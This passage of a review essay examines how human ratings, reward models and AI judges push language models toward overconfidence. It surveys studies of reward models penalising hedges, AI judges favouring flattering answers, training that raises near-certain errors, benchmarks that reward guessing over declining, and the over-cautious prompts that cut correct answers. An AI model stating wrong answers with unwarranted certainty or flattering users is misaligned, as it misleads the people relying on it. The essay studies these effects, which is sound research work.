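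In Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, doctors gave advice only slightly less weight when it was further from their own estimates. The study gave 157 general practitioners in Britain descriptions of imaginary patients, followed by a cancer-risk estimate from an established algorithm. On average, the doctors moved 54% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate. They may have had more confidence in the algorithm's knowledge than the students had in their fellow students'.

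*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen with a machine's help. Some participants put less trust in recommendations far from their own estimates and some put more, but simply averaging their own estimate with the machine's best described most participants. Unlike one-shot raters, participants saw the true proportion after every trial, so they could learn how good the machine was.

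People in these advice experiments were never asked which advice they liked best, so the results are only indirect evidence that raters would penalize unusual answers.

### Bold experts and public attention

The best-known evidence that boldness is rewarded comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers about two decades of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who explained events through one big idea, were less accurate than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

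This fits the suspicion that audiences reward bold answers without checking them, but it doesn't separate the effect of unusual content from that of style. A hedgehog's forecast may be confident, simple and dramatic as well as unusual, and some hedgehogs defend conventional views. Fame could also make experts more confident. A television producer choosing one guest from dozens wants someone viewers will remember, whereas raters are usually told to choose the more helpful or accurate answer.

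### When standing out helps

The producer's choice resembles a contest with many similar entrants, where an unusual forecast has an advantage because few others would share the prize. Similarly, a reader who has just seen seven jokes about coffee getting mugged might welcome a different eighth joke, even a slightly weaker one. When a rater sees only two answers, there is much less repetition, so an unusual answer benefits less from being different.

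Raters should be most likely to reward originality in creative work, since scholars usually define creativity as novelty combined with value. But a rater who sees only one story can't tell whether many others resemble it. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the trained models' stories had 63% less variety. One-shot raters can therefore reward each story for its polish while the collection as a whole becomes monotonous.

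Novelty alone also seems to do little to raise ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study in which Peeperkorn and colleagues varied temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable words more often when it is raised. Higher temperatures were only weakly related to how novel the stories seemed and more strongly related to incoherence, which keeps raters from enjoying a story's originality.

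On factual questions, an outlier answer has a further disadvantage because the informed consensus is usually right. Raters are less likely to vote for the outlier if they can recognise the truth, or if they share the consensus and prefer what they already believe. "It's the starter motor" might still win by offering a striking explanation or a useful test, but the rater would then be rewarding the explanation or the test. An outlier has its best chance when many raters share a misconception, because the answer that most informed people would reject may then sound familiar to them.

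## Do AI judges and reward models share the preference?

In RLHF, people judge only the answers in the preference data. During training, the reward model scores every answer the chatbot produces, so most of the ratings that shape the chatbot come from a model. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) points out that developers also increasingly use AI judges instead of human raters. A reward model could turn people's slight dislike of hedging into a strong one, or pick up a preference from the language model it was built from. Models are easier to test than people, because an experimenter can change a few words of an answer and have the model rescore it, thousands of times over.

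### Confidence scores on identical answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) answer. An added instruction explained the 0-to-10 scale, and each answer ended with a line such as "Confidence: 9". High scores were 7 to 10 and low scores were 0 to 3. The researchers ran four comparisons.

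| Comparison | What the reward models favoured |
|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected answer, no scores | Usually the chosen answer |
| Chosen answer with a low score against rejected answer with a high score | The rejected answer far more often than before |
| The same chosen answer with a high and a low score | Consistently the high score |
| The same rejected answer with a high and a low score | Consistently the high score |

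The pattern held for a conventional reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and for Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs, whose probabilities imply a reward.

Favouring high confidence is reasonable only in the better answer. The comparisons between identical answers don't show how strong the preference is. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so even a tiny bonus for "Confidence: 9" would win all of them. The second comparison is more informative because the bonus often outweighed a real difference in quality.

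Human raters can't have taught the models this preference directly, since preference data rarely contain such scores. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to numbers, or treated the 9 as a grade someone had given the answer.

Leng and colleagues corrected a reward model by training it further on four versions of each pair, with this loss:

−log σ[r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)] − log σ[r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)]

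Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss falls when the model scores high confidence above low confidence for chosen answers and does the reverse for rejected ones. The corrected model favoured low confidence in rejected answers, and it judged answers without confidence scores about as well as before. However, a rejected answer is only worse than its rival and may still be correct. For example, "It's the battery" could lose to a fuller answer that also blames the battery. Training on that pair would teach the reward model to prefer low confidence in a correct diagnosis.

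### Doubt expressed in words

To test wording instead of numbers, Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps give a plain opening more than a 99% chance of beating one that expresses uncertainty, and give one that expresses certainty a 94% chance. In the data that trained this model, raters had chosen answers that expressed uncertainty only 9% less often than plain ones.

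The reward model therefore seems to exaggerate the raters' preference, but the replies it scored were unfinished and named no city. Complete answers could produce much smaller gaps.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on complete answers. The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics, academic subjects and reasoning. Each answer came in two forms, "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The researchers argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the answers like this:

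right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

In this test, a reward model is accurate when it scores the right answer above a wrong answer stated directly. Adding doubt to the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. This figure appears as "22.6%" in the paper's text, but the results for individual models are in percentage points. The table also shows the penalty after a correction.

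| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a widely used reward-model leaderboard at the time, scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time on school mathematics. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged version higher in at most 10% of cases on any question set. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and question set showed a preference for hedged wrong answers.

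These figures probably overstate the penalty for a mild hedge such as "probably". The test's hedge expresses doubt twice, much like "I'm not sure, maybe it's", a phrase that hardly any of Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on. It also adds seven words to a four-word answer. In a separate test on mathematics solutions, the four newer models gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy, while the OpenAssistant model strongly favoured wordy ones, which could be one reason it had the smallest hedging penalty.

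### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed whatever part of each answer's list lay along that direction:

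h_new = h − (p · h) p

After the correction, the penalty almost disappeared, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%. The correction changed which answer a model favoured in 257 cases on that test. Another language model rated the newly favoured answers as more uncertain, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4 for the previously favoured ones.

A useful correction should make a reward model accept doubt where it is appropriate, not reward it everywhere. Fein and colleagues counted a model as unsure when it had ranked the unhedged answers wrongly. Before the correction, the newer models mostly preferred the direct version of the right answer even when they were unsure. Afterwards, they and the OpenAssistant model preferred the direct version 56% to 77% of the time when they had ranked the answers correctly, and 13% to 61% of the time when they had not. When the models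 were unsure, the figure was below half for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions were in school mathematics, where Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version 61% of the time and Skywork-Llama-8B was almost evenly split.

The corrected models therefore penalize doubt less on questions they get wrong. But a reward model that gets a question wrong isn't necessarily unsure, because it can score a wrong answer far above the others.

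### Judges that give verdicts

An AI judge reads the answers and states a verdict, so it may react to doubt differently from a reward model. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test on 2,000 question-answering items, where each answer contains a phrase that strengthens the claim, one that weakens it, or neither. The phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind in Zhou and colleagues' work, with the more common ones used more often. The judge checks each answer against a reference answer, so these phrases shouldn't affect its verdict. According to a summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not.

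This is compatible with people marking down hedged answers elsewhere, because someone who has the reference answer doesn't need to judge accuracy by tone. AI judges apparently penalised doubt even when they had the reference answer. In the image dataset, by contrast, the answers AI judges preferred contained more hedges, but those answers also differed in many other ways.

Newer judges may be less easily swayed by assertiveness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which measures how susceptible judges are to 12 biases, including one for assertiveness. Susceptibility to that bias was 35.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last two models date from early 2025, so tests on older judges probably overstate the problem in current ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less susceptible to assertiveness than to most of the other biases.

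AI judges seem to give superficial differences more weight when they see answers side by side, which Hsee's theory allows for in people as well. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that an AI judge favours but that don't make an answer better. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when it compared two answers directly, and in 9% when it scored each answer alone.

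Some of the difference could come from coarse scoring. Suppose a judge values two answers at 7.0 and 6.8, and a confident tone adds 0.3 to the second. The second answer then wins a direct comparison. But if the judge gives whole marks out of ten, both answers get 7 with or without the confident tone. The judge is equally biased either way, but rounding hides both the bias and the small difference in quality.

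Scoring answers one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee fair treatment of answers that express doubt. Reward models always score this way, and Fein and colleagues still found a large penalty for doubt.

### Where models depart from people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with people's choices on the same pairs of answers. The answers in each pair differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to show more of it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the comparison used the majority's choice.

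The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall. The figure was only about 15% for list formatting but over 50%, worse than chance, for vagueness and jargon. The AI judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

A reward model can both prefer vague answers and penalize doubt, because vague answers often contain no weakeners. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples begins "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition", which is broad but sounds certain. A reward model with both preferences might score "Cold weather affects batteries, wiring and starter motors" above "It's probably the battery". However, most of the questions used to test vagueness were about language-technology research, so the preference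 for vague answers may be weaker for everyday questions.

The training data explain some of the gap between models and people. In 2,500 pairs from the four reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. This slight preference could have trained the models to treat jargon as a sign of quality. Jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, but the rewritten answers contained more jargon without more expertise. Across the five features, the average correlation was 0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

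Researchers have tested models' reactions to unusual content much less. Besides the small study of predictable stories, the closest evidence concerns agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions for which reward models had ranked the answers correctly, then added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. If a driver writes "I think it's the starter motor", a reward model might therefore score that outlier answer higher, but only because it agrees with the driver.

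### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

To correct their reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on new pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to be vague, wordy or otherwise biased. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute these rises to overcorrection. The models had already favoured flattery less often than people did, and the new pairs made them favour it even less.

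A correction can also strengthen a bias that it didn't target. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama chatbot with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Without the penalty, the chatbot's stated confidence and its accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With λ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

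Expressing doubt takes extra words, which may be part of the explanation. At λ = 8, a 12-token caveat about the starter motor would subtract 0.96 points. Lamparth and colleagues give a more general reason, which is that features such as length and confidence tend to be positively or negatively correlated, so training against one affects the other.

In an invented example, 40% of a chatbot's answers before training are short and confident, 40% are long and hedged, 10% are short and hedged, and 10% are long and confident. The reward model gives 1 point for confidence, and β is 1. The formula for the trained model then gives these results.

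| Points for a long answer | Long answers after training | Confident answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 61% | 61% |
| 0 | 36% | 73% |
| −1 | 17% | 83% |

The reward for confidence is the same in every row. The length bonus had been lowering the share of confident answers, because most long answers were hedged. If length and confidence had been unrelated in the starting model, 73% of answers would have been confident in every row.

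Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this problem, because the test would correctly show that the model's preference for length is gone and its preference for confidence is unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to make that distinction. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a chatbot or select its answers, then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.

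*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) partly follows this approach. It estimates which features most affect a reward model's scores on a new dataset, then edits the last step of the score calculation to reduce several of those influences at once. This raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on JudgeBiasBench and by 8.3 and 18.0 points on two other benchmarks. Chatbots trained with an edited reward model were less wordy and flattered users less, and the quality of their answers stayed about the same. But the evaluation of those chatbots covered only quality, wordiness and flattery, so it could have missed a rise in confidence like the one Lamparth and colleagues found.

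### A judge's own calibration

A judge can favor confident answers without being overconfident in its own verdicts. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "definitely the battery" to "probably the battery". A judge that gives the first answer a 60% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated, even though it fully reproduces the raters' preference. A judge that ignores tone and assigns 50% predicts those raters less accurately, but it wouldn't train a chatbot to exaggerate.

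Li and colleagues trained two small language models to state the probability that voters would prefer the second of two answers. The reward was 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the vote, which counted as 1 if the second answer won and 0 otherwise. Exaggerating the probability lowers this score on average, as with the mechanics' forecasts. Training lowered the expected calibration error from 0.118 to 0.088 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.185 to 0.102 for Qwen-2.5-7B. It also raised Gemma's agreement with the majority from 78% to 87%.

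The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played randomly chosen characters, so these judges became better calibrated to simulated voters. Using real people's votes wouldn't remove a preference for confidence either, because a judge trained to predict well what people like will also predict any dislike of hedging.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models' preference for confidence depends on whether they rank the answers correctly. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and noted which label scored best. They then measured how closely the best-scoring label tracked whether the model had ranked the answers correctly, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Removing the directions that represented the confidence labels raised this figure from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13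 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Applying the removal at half strength left the Llama model's figure unchanged. That model's preference for high confidence had contained useful information about correctness, and full removal eliminated much of it.

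## How ratings change a model's calibration

A preference for confident wording can grow a great deal in training. Suppose a chatbot can give the same diagnosis in two forms, "It's the battery" and "It's probably the battery", and raters choose the unhedged form 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. At the optimum of the usual training objective,

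trained odds of the unhedged form = starting odds × exp(0.20/β)

If the chatbot starts out using each form half the time, it ends up using the unhedged form 88% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.05.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum without rescaling the rewards. They also assume that raters prefer the unhedged form equally strongly whether or not doubt is justified.

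The formula applies to each question separately, so a chatbot that already hedges more on questions it is more likely to get wrong changes less evenly. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The chatbot gets 90% of the easy questions right and hedges on 10% of them, and it gets 50% of the hard questions right and hedges on 90% of them. Within each half, hedging is unrelated to accuracy.

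| | Start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered without a hedge | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Hard questions answered without a hedge | 10% | 45% | 86% |
| Accuracy of all unhedged answers | 86% | 77% | 71% |

The chatbot still gets 70% of all questions right, but an unhedged answer is now a much weaker sign of accuracy. The remaining hedged answers are still right about half the time, so testing only those would not reveal the problem.

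Amplification can also help calibration, but only if raters can tell when doubt is justified. For example, if raters chose the unhedged form 55% of the time on easy questions but only 45% on hard ones, training with β = 0.1 would cut unhedged answers to hard questions from 10% to 1.5%.

### Three kinds of confidence

The example concerns the confidence a chatbot expresses through its choice of words, but a chatbot has two other kinds of confidence. One is the probability it gives to an answer, which researchers can read directly in multiple-choice tests or estimate by asking the same question many times. The other is a number it states, such as "70%" or "Confidence: 9".

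Training can damage one of these without damaging another. A chatbot that has stopped writing "probably" might still name the starter motor in 30 of 100 attempts, and might still reply "70%" when asked how sure it is. But a driver who reads one answer and doesn't ask a follow-up question would see only "It's the battery".

The reverse can happen even if raters ignore tone and always recognise the right diagnosis. Raters then prefer the battery to the starter motor in 70% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. With β = 0.1, a chatbot that initially named the battery 70% of the time would end up naming it more than 99.9% of the time. The battery is the best single guess, so naming it almost every time is sensible, but the chatbot's internal probability no longer reflects the 30% chance that the guess is wrong. Its wording could still convey that uncertainty if it had also learned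 to write "probably".

### The probabilities inside the model

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI plotted the probability the model gave to each option on multiple-choice exam questions against how often that option was right. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, the two matched almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074.

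The plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they don't show which step made calibration worse. GPT-4 also remained well calibrated on some questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

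In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times, grouped the ordinary-sentence answers by meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers were "Paris", confidence was 70%. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

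They also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was further trained on preference pairs and was clearly miscalibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. If a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% would improve its text prediction, so training on prediction tends to remove such errors. Training on preferences doesn't correct them, because it favours answers that earn higher rewards, whatever their chance of being right.

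In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to follow a Llama model through four stages of training. They counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 95%.

| Latest stage of training | Near-certain answers, out of all answers | Near-certain errors | Errors among near-certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
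| Predicting text | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| Imitating examples | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| Preference pairs | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 28% | 852 | 13% |

Near-certain errors became more than 13 times as common, partly because the model gave about four times as many near-certain answers, most of them right. The error rate among those answers roughly tripled, to 13%. That rate alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because an answer made of three tokens with a probability of 95% each has a probability of only 86%. The direction of change is more informative than the totals. The increase began before the model saw any preference pairs and continued in the last stage, where the reward came from checking answers.

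The paper's results are also inconsistent in places. In one table, post-training lowers a Mistral model's accuracy from 52% to 42%. In another, it raises the same model's accuracy on both sets of questions that make up the test.

The method of training on preference pairs may itself contribute. If many raters judge the same pair and 55% choose the unhedged answer, the best gap in reward is again 0.20. But if each pair has only one label, widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers always reduces the training error. Huang and colleagues prove that this pressure never disappears, however large the gap becomes.

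In a stress test, the researchers trained a Mistral model repeatedly on the same preference pairs. Near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then capped the gap, setting the cap lower where the starting model had been less certain. With the cap, the model made 1,559 near-certain errors after eight passes, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. But after one pass the cap prevented only 39 errors, so it helps mainly when training goes on for too long.

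### The number a model states

Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, models trained only to imitate examples gave a broad range of scores, while versions trained on preferences gave mostly high ones.

They then trained Llama and Mistral models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for raising a chatbot's reward. The results were mixed, although they write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. They tested the Llama model on six sets of questions, with and without reasoning before the answer, and its ECE fell in nine of the 12 cases. The Mistral model's ECE rose on five of the six sets when it answered directly, though never by more than 0.017.

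A model can become more confident and better calibrated at the same time if its accuracy improves enough. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table's figure for the Llama model's average confidence when it answered CommonsenseQA directly is an estimate based on this sum.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
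|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72% | 0.21 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 94% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77% | 0.22 | nearly 100% |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 82% |

The middle row is a control for PPO-M, one of two fixes that Leng and colleagues propose. Both used training data in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence. The control used the ordinary reward model, while PPO-M used a corrected one that no longer favours high confidence in rejected answers. The comparison therefore isolates the reward model's effect. With the ordinary reward model, the chatbot said it was nearly certain almost every time. This is strong evidence that a biased reward model can cause a chatbot to state confidence numbers that are too high.

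PPO-C keeps the ordinary reward model but changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and then adjusts that score:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is a running average of recent scores. After each batch of answers, Δ becomes 10% of the batch's average score plus 90% of its old value.

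Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% and 0.8 at 20%. The model therefore earns more by stating high confidence in above-average answers and low confidence in below-average ones.

Neither repair requires anyone to know the right answers, so both are easy to add to existing training, but neither is a proper scoring rule. Under PPO-C, the reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so a model whose answer is likely to score even slightly above average does best by stating 100% confidence. PPO-M's corrected reward model was trained only on high and low confidence scores, so it had no examples showing when a 5 is appropriate.

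The repairs also seem to have done more to lower the models' stated confidence overall than to make it higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Leng and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the Llama model's AUC was 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C.

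The Mistral model is an extreme case. On a set of science questions, PPO-M lowered its ECE from 0.097 to 0.011, which is almost perfect, but its AUC was 0.51, close to chance. A model that is right 89% of the time can get such a result by giving about 89% confidence for every answer. Its confidence would be accurate on average, but users couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

The repairs had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the Llama model scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

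Post-training may harm the calibration of a model's stated confidence less than that of its internal probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the confidence that post-trained models stated as a number was better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. It also cites evidence that stated numbers tend to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty.

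### The words a model chooses

Zhou and colleagues asked models from different stages of training to express their certainty while answering exam questions. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version trained on examples used more weakeners than strengtheners, while a version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 base and chat models differed in the same way.

This fits the idea that RLHF discourages doubt, but Llama 2's chat versions had been through both imitation training and RLHF, so either could have caused the reversal. The GPT-3 comparison includes a version trained by imitation but not yet by RLHF. However, it covers only one model family, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between versions.

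The result also seems to conflict with the preference data, where raters liked strengtheners slightly less than plain text. The prompts may explain this. A model that must express its certainty can't easily give a plain answer, so it mainly chooses between doubt and certainty. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that ranked plain statements first and doubt last. A chatbot trained with a similar one might therefore use strengtheners when asked about its certainty and plain statements otherwise.

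Counting strengtheners (expressions of certainty) doesn't measure calibration, because using more of them would be justified if the RLHF model were right more often. The better test is how often confident answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues report this for chatbots but not for the base models, so we don't know how much RLHF contributes.

### Rival explanations

Biased ratings are only one possible cause of overconfidence. The other explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one part of training at a time.

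| Possible cause | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters dislike doubt | Hedges disappear even where they are justified | Train on the same preference pairs with and without balancing the tone |
| Training concentrates on high-scoring answers | Internal probabilities become extreme even if ratings ignore tone | Use a reward that can't see the wording |
| Examples contain facts the model doesn't know | Overconfidence begins during imitation | Vary the share of unfamiliar facts in the examples |
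| The chat format encourages certainty | Overconfidence shrinks without the format | Give one trained model the same questions in both formats |

Right-or-wrong grading provides a version of the second test, because it involves no rater who might prefer confident answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were already overconfident on mathematics, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 0.3, and became more confident when training rewarded only correct answers. After the last stage of its training, the Llama model also gave 231 more wrong answers with near-certainty. So training can make models more overconfident even without biased raters.

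Benchmarks can create a similar incentive. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score would then tend to keep the one that guesses, whatever the raters preferred.

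The evidence on the effect of training with unfamiliar facts is weaker. A model trained on examples that state facts it has no basis for might learn to state other things without a basis too. The rise in near-certain errors during imitation is compatible with this, but a model could also become more certain by learning to give short answers in a fixed style. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) instead investigates whether the knowledge a model already has causes poor calibration. An experiment to test the effect of unfamiliar facts would need to compare them with familiar ones while keeping the style of the examples the same.

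Huang and colleagues tested the chat format directly and concluded that changes to the models themselves explain most of the overconfidence, but their counts of near-certain errors suggest otherwise.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The bare question also lacked an instruction to answer concisely, so some of the drop may come from longer answers, in which near-certainty is harder to reach. Training and format are hard to separate completely, because post-training teaches a model to respond to the format. But even without the chat format, all three models made at least four times as many near-certain errors as their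 base versions, so the format can't explain the whole increase.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. The answer is the same in both cases, so a fixed set of facts inside the model can't account for the difference.

Further training doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured the calibration of models that answer questions about images, both before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some sets of questions but improved on more.

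The evidence that human ratings harm calibration is strongest for confidence that a model states as a number, because swapping the reward model changed the outcome. It is weakest for the model's internal probabilities, which can become extreme even when the reward is perfectly accurate. For wording, the comparison between training stages suggests that RLHF is responsible. Settling that question would require training two otherwise identical chatbots, one on tone-balanced human ratings and one on ordinary ones, which nobody in these studies did.

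### When models become too cautious

Training on ratings can also make a model express too much doubt. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's 2022 models, after raters followed instructions to reward humility. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Anthropic's Claude, used more weakeners than strengtheners. That caution may be warranted, because smaller models tend to make more mistakes.

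Internal probabilities can be too low as well. When Nakkiran and colleagues let models reason step by step about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over the others was often modest. If 30 of 50 attempts agree, for example, the model's confidence is 60%, even though its answer is almost certainly correct. Base models showed this underconfidence too, so preference training can't be its only cause. On harder, competition-style problems, post-trained models that reasoned first were overconfident instead.

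Asking for more caution can make a model less useful without making it much more reliable. Huang and colleagues told a Llama model to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. Near-certain errors fell by only 5.6%, and the model kept 65% of its near-certain right answers. When the model was asked to review its answers, errors fell by 4.9% and it kept 81% of the right ones. A slightly newer Llama model kept only 2% of its right answers under the same review. The study changed only the prompts, but developers who reward caution in general during training could run into the same problem.

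### Where the leading models stand in 2026

Researchers now test whether the newest models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of difficult factual questions from several fields, which a model can answer or decline. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining leaves it unchanged. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

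In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In its first results from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. By late 2026, it listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The test has since been updated, so small differences between these dates may not mean much.

Models with similar scores can behave very differently. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the share of wrong answers among the questions Gemini didn't get right. Artificial Analysis reports 68% accuracy for Fable 5.1. Combined with the index scores, these figures imply roughly the following results.

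| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but when it didn't, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini declined much more readily. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Fable, but Gemini is probably safer for someone who can't.

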